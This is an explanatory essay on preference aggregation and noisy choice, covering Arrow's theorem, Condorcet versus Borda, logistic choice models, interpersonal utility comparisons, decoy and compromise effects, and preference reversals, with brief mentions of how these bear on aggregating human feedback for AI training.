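Pairwise majority fails the second condition because of Condorcet's cycle. Borda and plurality both fail the last. Under Borda, if the 40 people in the 60/40 population move C from second place to last, nobody changes their mind about A and B, but A's 140–120 lead becomes a 160–140 lead for B. Under plurality, if the 25 people who rank C, B, A in the 40/35/25 population switch to B, A, C, they still prefer B to A, but B now has 60 first choices and overtakes A.

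Arrow's condition is easy to confuse with Luce's IIA. Luce's condition applies when the menu changes but preferences stay the same. Arrow's condition requires that, with the options fixed, the group's ranking of A and B not change when people change their minds about C. An experiment can test Luce's condition, but choice data cannot violate Arrow's, because it is a requirement on the rule an analyst applies to the data. The 40/35/25 population violates Luce's IIA, yet pairwise majority satisfies Arrow's condition when applied to those people.

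Arrow contributed to the confusion by motivating his condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the poll, where the set of candidates seems to shrink while everyone's preferences stay the same. Scholars have argued ever since over whether he mixed up two different conditions.

For choice data, the theorem matters only when someone wants a single ranking for the group, not for questions such as how many people prefer A to B. Larger samples don't help, because the theorem applies even when everyone's ranking is known. Any method that ranks three or more options for every possible population, respects unanimity and has no dictator must sometimes let the order of A and B depend on how people rank C. This doesn't make every population hard to rank, because the conditions apply to a rule across all possible lists. For a particular list, the majorities and the Borda count may agree,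 as they do for the 40/35/25 population.

### Ways around the theorem

One way to avoid majority cycles is to give up the unrestricted domain. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Papa bear wants his porridge as hot as possible, Mama bear wants it as cold as possible, and Baby bear likes it warm, with hot as second best. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of people, which prevents ties, pairwise majorities always form a ranking. The median person's favourite ranks first, which in this example is Baby bear's warm porridge.

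With three options, preferences are single-peaked if there is one option that nobody ranks last. Condorcet's cycle fails this test because each option is last for a third of the population. The 40/35/25 population passes because nobody ranks B last, and the 60/40 population passes because nobody ranks A last. Single-peaked preferences guarantee a majority ranking, but other voting rules can still produce different results. Plurality picks a different winner from the majority ranking in the 40/35/25 population, and Borda does so in the 60/40 population.

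Many options also differ in more than one respect. Brandl and Brandt quote a survey by Michel Le Breton and John Weymark, who conclude that the restrictions economists usually place on preferences avoid Arrow's problem satisfactorily only when the options vary along one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. A single dimension may describe porridge temperatures or tax rates fairly well, but it is less plausible for laptops or essays.

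Another way to try to avoid the impossibility is to collect more than rankings. In Condorcet's cycle, if each group gets utilities of 2, 1 and 0 from its first, second and third choices, the options tie with a mean utility of 1. If the first group cares twice as much, with utilities of 4, 2 and 0, the means become 1.67 for A, 1.33 for B and 1 for C. But doubling that group's utilities changes none of its choices. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that numerical utilities avoid the impossibility only if they are also comparable between people. Maskin doubts that anyone can obtain such utilities reliably, because we can check a claimed ranking by offering the person the choice but have no similar check on a claimed utility.

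If an odd number of people grade every option, ranking the options by median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. This depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good" and "poor". If their standards can differ arbitrarily, a result similar to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

A third possibility is to let the group's answer be a lottery. Brandl and Brandt assume that a person prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to produce the option they like better, and they don't require the group's preferences to be transitive. Exactly one rule that treats everyone equally then satisfies Arrow's remaining conditions. It picks a Condorcet winner for certain if there is one, and otherwise uses a maximal lottery. In Condorcet's cycle each option gets a one-third chance. For the 100 delegates, the chances are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. If people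 compare lotteries by expected utility instead, the impossibility returns when there are at least four options. A lottery is useful to someone who must pick an option, but it doesn't give an analyst a ranking.

### Condorcet against Borda

The case for electing a Condorcet winner is that it is stable, since no challenger could defeat it head to head. Another advantage for choice data is that the majority between A and B stays the same whatever other options the analyst includes, and it directly predicts which one would sell better if a shop stocked only those two.

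Supporters of Borda reply that a majority may barely care while the minority cares a great deal. Baharad and Nitzan (2010), in *Condorcet vs. Borda in Light of a Dual Majoritarian Approach*, accept that majority-based rules can disregard the minority entirely and that Borda reduces this problem, but only by weakening the majority principle.

The mathematician Donald Saari raises a different objection, using an example that Condorcet himself devised against Borda. Of 81 voters, 30 rank the candidates in the order ABC, 1 ACB, 29 BAC, 10 BCA, 10 CAB and 1 CBA. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but Borda's method gives B 109 points and A 101. Condorcet pointed out that B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first places and 39 second places. A points system could therefore put A ahead only by giving more points for second place than for first.

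Saari separates out 30 voters who form a Condorcet cycle, with 10 people holding each of its three rankings, and three more who form a cycle in the opposite direction. He argues that the opinions within each cycle cancel out because they treat all three options symmetrically. That leaves 20 people who rank A, B, C and 28 who rank B, A, C, so B should win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner and also ignore cycles in this way.

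Whether the cycles cancel depends on whether we compare all three options or only two. The 30 people in the larger cycle are evenly divided over the three options, but 20 of them prefer A to B and only 10 prefer B to A. They would keep those preferences if C were removed, and A would beat B by one vote overall. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, Risse (2005) rejects both Saari's objections to majority rule and his case for Borda, though he thinks neither side can convince the other.

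Borda has advantages that don't depend on cancelling cycles. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) stresses that Borda uses whole rankings, while plurality ignores everything below first place. Borda also never ranks a Condorcet winner below a Condorcet loser, because a Condorcet winner must win more than half of its comparisons on average and a Condorcet loser fewer than half. Plurality can rank them in that order, as the 40/35/25 population shows.

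Maskin replaces Arrow's condition with a weaker one, under which the group's ranking of A and B may also depend on how many options each person places between them. Plurality fails even this weaker condition. The 25 people who switched from C, B, A to B, A, C had nothing between A and B before or after, yet their switch reversed the plurality order of A and B. Maskin proves that a rule that satisfies the weaker condition, along with several others that nearly every standard voting rule meets, must be the Borda count. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a condition.

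The result depends on all the conditions. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy Maskin's weaker condition, treat voters and candidates equally and respond sensibly to changes in support, yet are far from Borda. To exclude such rules, Maskin also requires consistency between groups. If several separate groups have the same strict ranking, its top option must stay on top when the groups merge. I see little reason to object to this mild requirement.

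 The more doubtful step is the weaker condition itself, because it allows inferior copies of A to lift A above B.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes another common criticism of Borda, that it favours bland options most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others dislike. In the 60/40 population, A is everyone's first or second choice, while B is the favourite of 60 people and the last choice of 40. Whether A's broad acceptability should count for more than B's majority depends on what the ranking is for. With Condorcet's 81 voters, someone forecasting a contest between A and B should pick A, which wins by 41 to 40. Someone who needs an option to put against a randomly chosen rival from the same list should pick B, which wins 67% of its comparisons, while A wins 62%.

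## Noisy choices and strength of preference

When everyone follows a fixed ranking, a person who slightly prefers B chooses it as reliably as a person who strongly prefers it. Real people waver, usually more when the options seem close. Choice shares then depend on how many people prefer each option, how strongly they prefer it, and how precisely they choose. Even when A and B are the only options, which one is chosen more often can change without a change in anyone's tastes.

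### Lopsided errors in one person

Suppose B is better for someone by an amount v, but they perceive a difference of v + ε when choosing, where ε is an error that varies each time. They choose A whenever ε is below −v. If the median error is below −v, they choose A more than half the time.

For example, suppose B's advantage, v, is 1. The person underrates it by 2 on 60% of occasions and overrates it by 3 on the other 40%, so the errors average zero. But A looks better by 1 whenever the person underrates B's advantage, so they choose A 60% of the time.

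Under the classical definition, a person prefers the option they choose more than half of the time, so this person prefers A. The choices reverse the person's preference only if we define preference by higher average utility. That definition makes sense if ε is a mistake. If ε is a change of taste, the person does want A on 60% of occasions, and B has the higher average utility only because they want B much more than A on the other 40%.

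*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors averaging zero can produce any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose someone values a gamble at $10 and can choose either the gamble or $11. If they overvalue the gamble by $2 on 80% of occasions and undervalue it by $8 on the rest, their errors average zero, but they turn down the $11 80% of the time.

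Symmetric errors rule this out. If errors of +x and −x are equally likely for every x, the median error is zero, so the person chooses the better option at least half of the time. A median of zero is enough, even without symmetry. Many standard models, including the Luce model, have symmetric errors because they assume that the errors in the two options' utilities are independent and have the same distribution. The difference between two such errors is symmetric, however skewed that distribution is. But people may judge a familiar option accurately and an unfamiliar one badly, and then the two errors have different distributions.

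Lopsided noise can also come from changing attitudes to risk. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) considers a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The person's utility from an amount m is m^α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. They prefer the gamble only when α is above 1, so they take the sure payment 60% of the time. But the gamble's advantage in utility can reach 2.31, while its disadvantage is at most about 0.83, and on average the gamble gives about 0.05 more utility.

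That average depends on how we scale the utilities. The formula gives the sure payment a utility of 1 on every occasion. If we instead fix the utility of receiving 20 at 1, every choice stays the same, but the sure payment now has the higher average utility, again by about 0.05. Comparing utilities therefore requires deciding what to hold constant, even for one person on two different days.

Choice data alone can't show whether noise is symmetric. No matter how many times someone chooses between A and B, their choices reveal only how often they perceive B as better, not by how much. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the noise, choice probabilities reveal no preference between any two options. Data on more pairs don't help, although response times sometimes can.

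Assumptions about noise can determine which theory the data support. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by David Buschena and David Zilberman in which the data supported alternatives to expected utility theory if the noise was assumed to be equally large in every choice. The alternatives did no better than expected utility when the noise was allowed to vary.

### The same tastes at two levels of precision

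For a population, assume that everyone's noise is symmetric, so each person chooses the option they prefer more than half of the time. Let d be the utility a person gets from B minus the utility they get from A. Then

B's share = the average over people of F(η × d), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

F is the logistic function, which gives each person Bradley-Terry choice probabilities. The number η measures precision. At η = 0 everyone chooses at random, and when η is large people choose their preferred option almost every time.

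Suppose 60% of people get 1 more unit of utility from B than from A, and 40% get 3 more units from A than from B. Most people prefer B, but mean utility is 0.6 higher with A, because 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

| Precision η | Chance of choosing B in the 60% group | Chance of choosing B in the 40% group | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 45.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.01% | 57.2% |
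| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60% |

At η = 1, A leads, so the shares match the order of mean utility but reverse the majority preference. At η = 3, B leads, so the shares match the majority preference but reverse the order of mean utility. The lead switches from A to B at a precision of about η = 1.57.

A person's pull on the share is how far their probability of choosing B is from one half. At η = 1, each person in the 40% group has a pull of 0.453 towards A and each person in the 60% group has a pull of 0.231 towards B, a ratio of 1.96. Because the 40% group is outnumbered by 60 to 40, A leads only when this ratio is above 1.5, as it is here. At η = 3, the pulls are 0.500 and 0.453, a ratio of 1.10, so B leads.

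The logistic function is nearly straight around zero and flattens as it approaches 0 and 1. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, give its slope at indifference as one quarter of the precision, η. When choices are very imprecise, a person whose utilities for two options differ by d therefore chooses the better one with a probability about ηd/4 above one half, and the choice shares rank the options by mean utility. Greater precision makes people with weak preferences choose their preferred option more often, but people with strong preferences already choose theirs nearly every time, so their effect on the shares can't grow much.

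A straight-line F would avoid the problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), a study of worst-case welfare loss in AI training, describes an earlier model in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to the utility they get from it. The expected number of votes for each option then equals its total utility.

If F is curved, choice shares don't determine which option has the higher mean utility, even when the precision is known exactly. If everyone preferred B by just under 0.1 and chose with η = 3, B would also get 57%, and mean utility would favour B. Halpern and colleagues point out that unless F is linear, populations with different mean utilities can produce identical shares. Comparing more options doesn't solve the problem either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a case in which the pairwise data look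 as if everyone were indifferent, although one option has the highest mean utility.

Different ways of asking the same question may also differ in precision. In many experiments on risk, researchers ask people to choose between two options and also to state how much an option is worth. O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 747 such experiments, and in roughly 70–80% of them, the safer option did better in the choices than in the valuations. A difference in precision alone could make choices and valuations disagree. If the people in the table chose with η = 1 and gave valuations with η = 3, 46% of choices and 57% of valuations would favour B, even though their tastes stayed the same. Researchers have often concluded instead that people have no stable preferences, or that one of the methods is biased.

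Using only such percentages, O'Donoghue and colleagues could not reject stable preferences in 80–90% of the experiments, partly because the test is weak. When they could match each person's choices to their valuations, and assumed normally distributed tastes and noise, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. But neither method consistently made people look more cautious.

### Consistent choosers have more influence

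Precision can also differ between people. Suppose the 40% who prefer A gain only 1 from it, just as the others gain 1 from B, but choose with η = 3 while the others choose with η = 1. The share depends only on the product of η and d, so B still gets 46%. But now B has the higher mean utility, by 0.2, as well as majority support. A leads because its supporters nearly always choose it, while B's supporters choose A more than a quarter of the time.

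Repeating the choice wouldn't distinguish this population from the original one at η = 1, because in both, 60% of people choose B 73% of the time and the other 40% choose A 95% of the time. Someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can choose each option as often as someone who cares less but chooses carefully.

This matters most when consistency is related to the side people take. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that, in a set of harm ratings, the people who rated more consistently also judged the content more harmful. Majority verdicts from repeatedly drawn panels of five raters differed noticeably depending on whether the panels came from the more consistent half, the less consistent half or everyone. Leaving out the inconsistent raters would therefore make the verdicts stricter as well as less noisy. That would be an improvement if their leniency came from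 careless rating, but not if it was their real opinion.

Some researchers estimate a separate precision for each person who rates AI responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes models in which higher precision means that a person's choices follow an underlying order of rewards more closely. If everyone shares the same rewards, differences in consistency reveal differences in precision. If people's rewards differ, a reliable person with weak preferences may get a low precision estimate. The review also notes that a single value per person can't describe someone who is reliable in some contexts but not in others.

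### More risk-averse, yet likelier to gamble

Similar problems arise when researchers use noisy choices to measure a trait such as risk aversion. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that standard random utility models can imply that a more risk-averse person chooses a risky gamble more often than a less risk-averse person does.

In the working paper, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) compare a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The utility of an amount m is m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω measures risk aversion, and people prefer the gamble only if ω is below about 0.19. The usual model adds independent noise to the utility of each option. Apesteguia and Ballester propose adding the noise to ω instead and call this a random parameter model. The percentages below follow from their formulas with logistic noise and a precision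 of 1.

| Risk aversion ω | Chance of gambling, noise added to utility | Chance of gambling, noise added to ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.19 | 49% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

In the standard model, someone with ω = 5 takes the gamble twice as often as someone with ω = 0.75. Both still choose the $5 more than half the time, so neither person's choices reverse their own preference. But it would be wrong to infer that the person who gambles more often is less risk-averse.

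This happens because, in the standard formula, the utilities of both options approach zero as ω increases, so the difference between them shrinks. The noise stays the same size, so choices become more random. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for this utility formula and another common one, the problem arises once ω is high enough for every pair in which one gamble is riskier than the other and neither is better at every level of risk aversion. It occurs with any independent, identically distributed noise added to the utilities.

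Risk aversion then becomes hard to estimate. At a precision of 1, a person who gambles 33% of the time could have ω = 2 or ω = 0.32. If they gamble only 10% of the time, no value fits, and the best estimate is 0.75 however cautious they are. If the noise is on ω instead, the probability of gambling always falls as ω rises. Apesteguia and Ballester estimated risk aversion from the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment. The average was 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with the model that puts noise on ω. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

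Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, agree that the standard model has a serious flaw but think the criticism goes too far. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome, and one has a little extra risk among its best outcomes. An extremely risk-averse person thinks almost entirely about the worst outcome, so may barely care which gamble they get. A moderately risk-averse person has a stronger preference for the safer gamble and should choose it more reliably. In that case, the reversal in choice probabilities is reasonable, and the pair of gambles is a poor test of risk aversion.

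Their defence doesn't cover the choice between the gamble and the sure $5. The gamble is worth about $1.93 to the person at ω = 0.75 and about $1.03 at ω = 5, so the preference for the $5, measured in money, grows. Keffert and Schweizer propose adding the noise to such money differences, which makes the chance of gambling fall with risk aversion in this case. Unlike the random parameter model, this approach takes account of how strongly a person prefers an option, as well as which option they prefer.

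They also find that part of the problem comes from assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Under that assumption, the standard model compressed individual estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range. When noise could vary from person to person, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a utility function that is linear in the risk parameter, so the difference between options doesn't shrink as risk aversion grows.

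### What a comparison of utilities requires

The claim that A has the higher mean utility in the 60/40 example requires everyone's utility to be measured in the same unit. If one person gains 3 from A and another gains 1 from B, the first gain must really be three times as large. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change which option has the higher mean, because only their gain from one option over the other matters. But multiplying the utilities of the 60% by more than two would give B the higher mean.

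Choices don't supply this common unit, because they depend only on the product of precision and utility. An analyst who assumes the same η for everyone compares people's utilities by assuming that their errors are equally large. Another method gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. If A and B are the only options, the one that the majority prefers then has the higher mean utility. But adding an option that the 60% find terrible would shrink their measured gap between A and B, even if they never choose the new option.

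The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. He accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but considered them value judgements that economics could not test. Arrow took a similar view. Economists who accept this objection can still say that B is better than A if everyone prefers B, but they can't rank the two options in the 60/40 example by welfare.

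A less strict position is that we can roughly compare different people's utilities. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even limited comparability can settle some cases. In the example, someone who doesn't know the exact exchange rate might still be confident that a unit of utility for the 60% is worth less than twice as much as a unit for the 40%, which is enough to put A ahead.

### Majority against mean utility

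Majority rule doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options, it is the only rule that always gives an answer, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single voter's change of mind break a tie. Its defenders can say that it gives people equal influence without making claims about their feelings. It also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate how much they care. But May's theorem covers only rules that use the direction of each person's preference, so it can't show that strength should be ignored when we have evidence about it.

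Defenders of mean utility reply that ignoring strength of preference can leave people worse off on average. In the 60/40 example, choosing B gives people an average gain of 0.6 over the option they like less, while choosing A gives them 1.2. John Harsanyi asked in the 1950s what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the population. Someone who maximises expected utility would choose A, because a 40% chance of gaining 3 has a higher expected value than a 60% chance of gaining 1. Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities that explain a person's choices under risk need not measure how well off the person is. Harsanyi's argument also requires units of utility that are comparable between people, because the imagined chooser has to weigh one person's gain against another's.

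Even when people's utilities are comparable, the mean is not the only way to rank responses. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The means are equal, but Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first response because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change which response has the larger product, so Nash welfare avoids the problem of exchange rates. But it requires a meaningful zero for each person, which choices don't reveal either.

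Neither side can rely on the choice shares alone. The majority's favourite comes second at η = 1, and the option with the higher mean utility comes second at η = 3. Still, noise can make a count of choices a better guide to mean utility, because people with weak preferences split their choices between the options. Alipour and Goyal study a rule that picks the option winning the most pairwise majorities in a large population. They assume Luce-type noise and put utilities on a shared scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the chosen option has at least 46% of the highest possible mean utility at a precision of 1, 30% at 3 and 10% at 10. Without noise there is no such guarantee, because a nearly indifferent majority then always wins.

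## Context effects within one person

In most of the examples so far, a third option changed the order of A and B without changing how any one person compared them. In experiments, the other options on the menu can also change how one person compares A and B. This is called a context effect, and psychologists have mostly studied the attraction, compromise and similarity effects.

Suppose beer A costs $1.80 for a six-pack and scores 50 out of 100 for quality, while beer B costs $2.60 and scores 70. Adding a third beer, C, can make a person more likely to choose A relative to B in three ways, depending on C's price and quality.

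| Effect | Beer C | How C compares | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | $1.80, quality 40 | Costs the same as A but is worse | Fails | Fails |
| Compromise | $1.00, quality 30 | Cheaper and worse than both, so A becomes the middle option | Fails | Can fail |
| Similarity | $2.65, quality 71 | Almost the same as B | Fails | Holds |

IIA fails in all three cases because adding C changes the ratio of A's share to B's. In the attraction effect, A dominates C, meaning that A is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. Almost nobody chooses C, so if A's share grows relative to B's, it must also rise in absolute terms, which violates regularity. The compromise effect doesn't require A's share to rise. Suppose A and B each get 50% when offered as a pair, and adding C produces 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C. A's share has grown relative to B's but fallen by five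 points. In the similarity effect, C takes its share mainly from B, and A's share doesn't have to rise.

Most of these experiments show different menus to different people, so they measure choice shares. But averaging preserves regularity, so if adding C really raises A's share, at least some people have become more likely to choose A. A similarity effect in the shares is weaker evidence about individuals, since fixed differences in taste can produce it, as with the red and blue buses.

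### The founding experiments

Tversky explained the similarity effect in 1972 with a model called elimination by aspects, in which a person considers one attribute at a time and rejects every option that falls short on it. If price comes to mind first, the person rejects both B and its near-copy C and chooses A. If quality comes first, the person rejects A and is equally likely to choose B or C. When the two attributes are equally likely to come first, A and B each have a 50% chance of being chosen as a pair, but when C is added, A stays at 50% and B falls to 25%. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) cites earlier experiments that found the similarity effect in both individual choice probabilities and choice shares.

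Elimination by aspects satisfies regularity, which Luce described in 1977 as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. Huber and colleagues then contradicted it in an experiment where 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two numbers. Some menus added a decoy to two other options, a target that dominated it and a competitor that did not. On average, the decoy raised the target's share by about 9 points, although only 2% of choices went to the decoy itself. The gain was 13 points when the decoy matched the target on the target's strong attribute and was worse on the target's weak one, like beer C in the table's first row.

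Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They chose the target 56% of the time with the decoy and 53% without it. In 69 cases a student chose the target only when the decoy was present, and in 40 cases only when it was absent. Noise alone should produce about equal numbers of switches in each direction, so roughly 80 of these 109 switches could be ordinary inconsistency. Huber and colleagues suspected that some students had repeated their earlier answers, which would make the effect look smaller.

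An attraction effect can be large enough to reverse which of two options more people choose. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, gave 372 students a choice between a car with a smoother ride and one with better fuel economy. When the menu contained only these two cars, 39% chose the smoother car and 61% chose the economical one. When it also contained a decoy that the smoother car dominated, 62% chose the smoother car and 33% chose the economical one. When the economical car dominated the decoy instead, the shares were 23% and 76%.

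Simonson also predicted and found the compromise effect. Across five product categories, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle. Calculators with more functions, for example, had a higher chance of needing repair. One with 16 functions and a 3% chance of repair got 48% of choices when its rivals had 8 and 24 functions, but 26% when they had 24 and 32. Because these menus replaced one option with another, they don't test regularity.

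In another of his experiments, the extreme option was out of stock. People chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. When they saw only those two, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. That share rose to 66% when they also saw an unavailable 10-hour battery with no corrosion risk, and fell to 40% when the unavailable battery instead lasted 16 hours and had a 6% risk.

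In the best-known compromise experiment, from Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), people chose between Minolta cameras using pictures and descriptions from a shop catalogue. Of 106 people who saw models at $169.99 and $239.99, half chose each. Another 115 people saw those two and a $469.99 model, and 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

The middle camera's rise from 50% to 57% nominally breaks regularity, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in samples this small. The cheapest camera's fall is stronger evidence. If tastes were fixed and the most expensive camera's whole 21% came from people who would otherwise have bought the cheapest, the cheapest would still have 29%, not the 22% it got. Even a fall to 29% would require everyone who liked the most expensive camera best to like the middle one least, which is an odd ranking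 when the middle one lies between the others. Simonson and Tversky make the general point that, with ordinary stable preferences, an extreme option should take relatively more share from the middle option than from the opposite extreme.

Adding a middle option sometimes takes share mainly from one extreme. When people chose between a $39.99 Emerson cassette player and a $149.99 Sony, 51% took the Emerson. When they could also choose a $64.99 Sony, 9% took the Emerson and 43% took the expensive Sony. Simonson and Tversky found this pattern in several categories and suggested that people avoid the lowest quality option more than they avoid the highest priced one.

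### Comparing one attribute at a time

One family of explanations starts from the way people look at a menu. Eye-tracking studies show that people's gaze tends to move back and forth between two options on a single attribute before going on to another comparison. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, turn this into a model with four steps:

1. The person picks one option's value on one attribute, most often a value close to others they have in mind.
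2. They compare it with another value on the same attribute.
3. If it is clearly better, the option gains one point, however large the difference. An advantage of 10% counts half the time, and one of 20% almost always.
4. They repeat this until one option is far enough ahead of the average, and choose it.

If a decoy that costs $2.20 and has a quality of 40 is added to beers A and B, A beats it on both attributes. Between A and B alone, A wins on price and B wins on quality. With the decoy, A can win three of its four possible comparisons, losing only to B on quality, while B can win just two, both on quality. A therefore tends to collect points faster, although neither A nor B has changed.

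The compromise effect has a different cause in this model. Each of the three options wins half of its comparisons, but the middle one is closest to the other two, so people compare it more often and it gets more points. In the similarity effect, B and its near-copy are so alike that neither reliably beats the other, so they miss points that A can still win.

The values for comparison can also come from memory. Noguchi and Stewart describe a study in which shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between £0.50 and £1.50, the more likely the shopper was to choose the £1.50 gamble. In the model, those prices let £1.50 win more comparisons. Memory would also explain why context effects are weaker when people know a type of product well, because the values they remember dilute the influence of the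 menu.

Eye movements give the general approach some support. Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, found that people looked slightly longer at the option the menu favoured. In the model that best fitted the choices, evidence for an option builds up more slowly while the person is looking elsewhere. But that model underestimated the strongest attraction effects, and to fit the people who showed them it needed an extra mechanism, in which similar options inhibit each other.

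### Learning from the menu

Shoppers can also learn from a menu what other people want. Someone buying a camera may not know how much an extra feature is worth to them, but may know that they are a fairly typical photographer. If the shop adds a $470 model, the shopper can infer that other people want more from a camera than expected, and that the $240 model now suits a typical buyer. Switching to that model is a sensible response to new information, and the shopper's tastes stay the same. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* attributes this explanation of the compromise effect to Birger Wernerfelt, and to later work by Drazen Prelec, Wernerfelt and Florian Zettelmeyer.

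Similarly, Huber and colleagues suggested that people might take the decoy for a popular product and conclude that buyers like that end of the range. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) tested this with beer, cars and television sets in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, and found that the decoy's perceived popularity was one of seven factors that helped explain the effect.

If inference were the whole explanation, giving everyone the same information beforehand should remove the effects. Simonson and Tversky tried this by showing people five cameras, including all three from the experiment, before they saw a menu of two or three. The compromise effect remained. When they did the same with microwave ovens, an Emerson led a Panasonic by 57% to 43%, but trailed it by 27% to 60% when the menu also had a second Panasonic with a much smaller discount. The attraction effect also appears when people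 choose between gambles with stated odds and prizes. Simonson and Tversky describe one such study, in which participants played their chosen gambles for real money. Gambles were 17% more popular when they dominated another gamble on the menu.

These tests may not rule out another kind of inference. *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* (Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which people infer what is normal for the menu and value each attribute by how far it is above or below that. Suppose someone expects a quality of about 50, and gives this initial expectation and each new observation equal weight. A first beer with quality 70 exceeds the expectation by 20. Half of that counts, so the beer is worth +10, and the expectation rises to 60. A second beer with quality 50 then falls short by 10. The person is now surer of the average, so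 only a third of the shortfall counts, and the beer is worth about −3.3. If they had looked at it first, it would have been worth 0. The model produces all three context effects because an option's value depends on what else the person has seen.

### Choosing a gamble and naming its price

A person's ranking of two options can also change when the menu stays the same but the question changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared gambles with a high chance of a small prize to gambles with a low chance of a large one. In a typical pair, one gamble has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average payoffs are about $3.86 and $3.85.

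Many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this every time they chose the safer gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the odds. People give the odds more weight when they choose.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the result came from flaws in the experiments, such as the lack of real money, and published their own version in 1979. With real payments, people who chose the safer gamble priced the riskier one higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% when payments were hypothetical. The opposite reversal occurred 13% of the time with real payments. O'Donoghue and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that unequal noise in the two tasks could account for part of such a gap.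 In a population like this, the safer gamble would have the larger choice share but the lower average price.

### Do decoys work outside numerical displays?

In Huber and colleagues' original experiment, the options were described by little more than pairs of numbers. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the attraction effect typically disappeared when people experienced the products, for instance by tasting a drink. It also tended to disappear when only one attribute was visual, as with hotel rooms described by a price and a photo showing their quality. They argued that people can't easily make the necessary comparisons with such options, and doubted that the effect matters much in practice. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that they could rarely produce the effect with pictures or verbal descriptions.

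Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the target dominates the decoy and don't already have a firm preference between the target and the competitor. This plausibly explains the failures with photos, where dominance may be hard to see. But it makes the claim harder to test, since a missing condition can explain any failed experiment unless the researchers check for it in advance. The reply also doesn't establish how many real menus meet these conditions.

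The effect has sometimes appeared with physical goods. Simonson and Tversky let people handle paper towels and facial tissues before choosing one. When the menu included a poor towel, 63% chose the good towel and 28% chose the good tissue. When it included a poor tissue instead, the shares were 52% and 42%. People could easily feel the differences in quality, which fits the reply's first condition. In another experiment, 36% of people preferred an elegant Cross pen to $6, and 46% did when the menu also had an unattractive pen, but the difference was only marginally significant.

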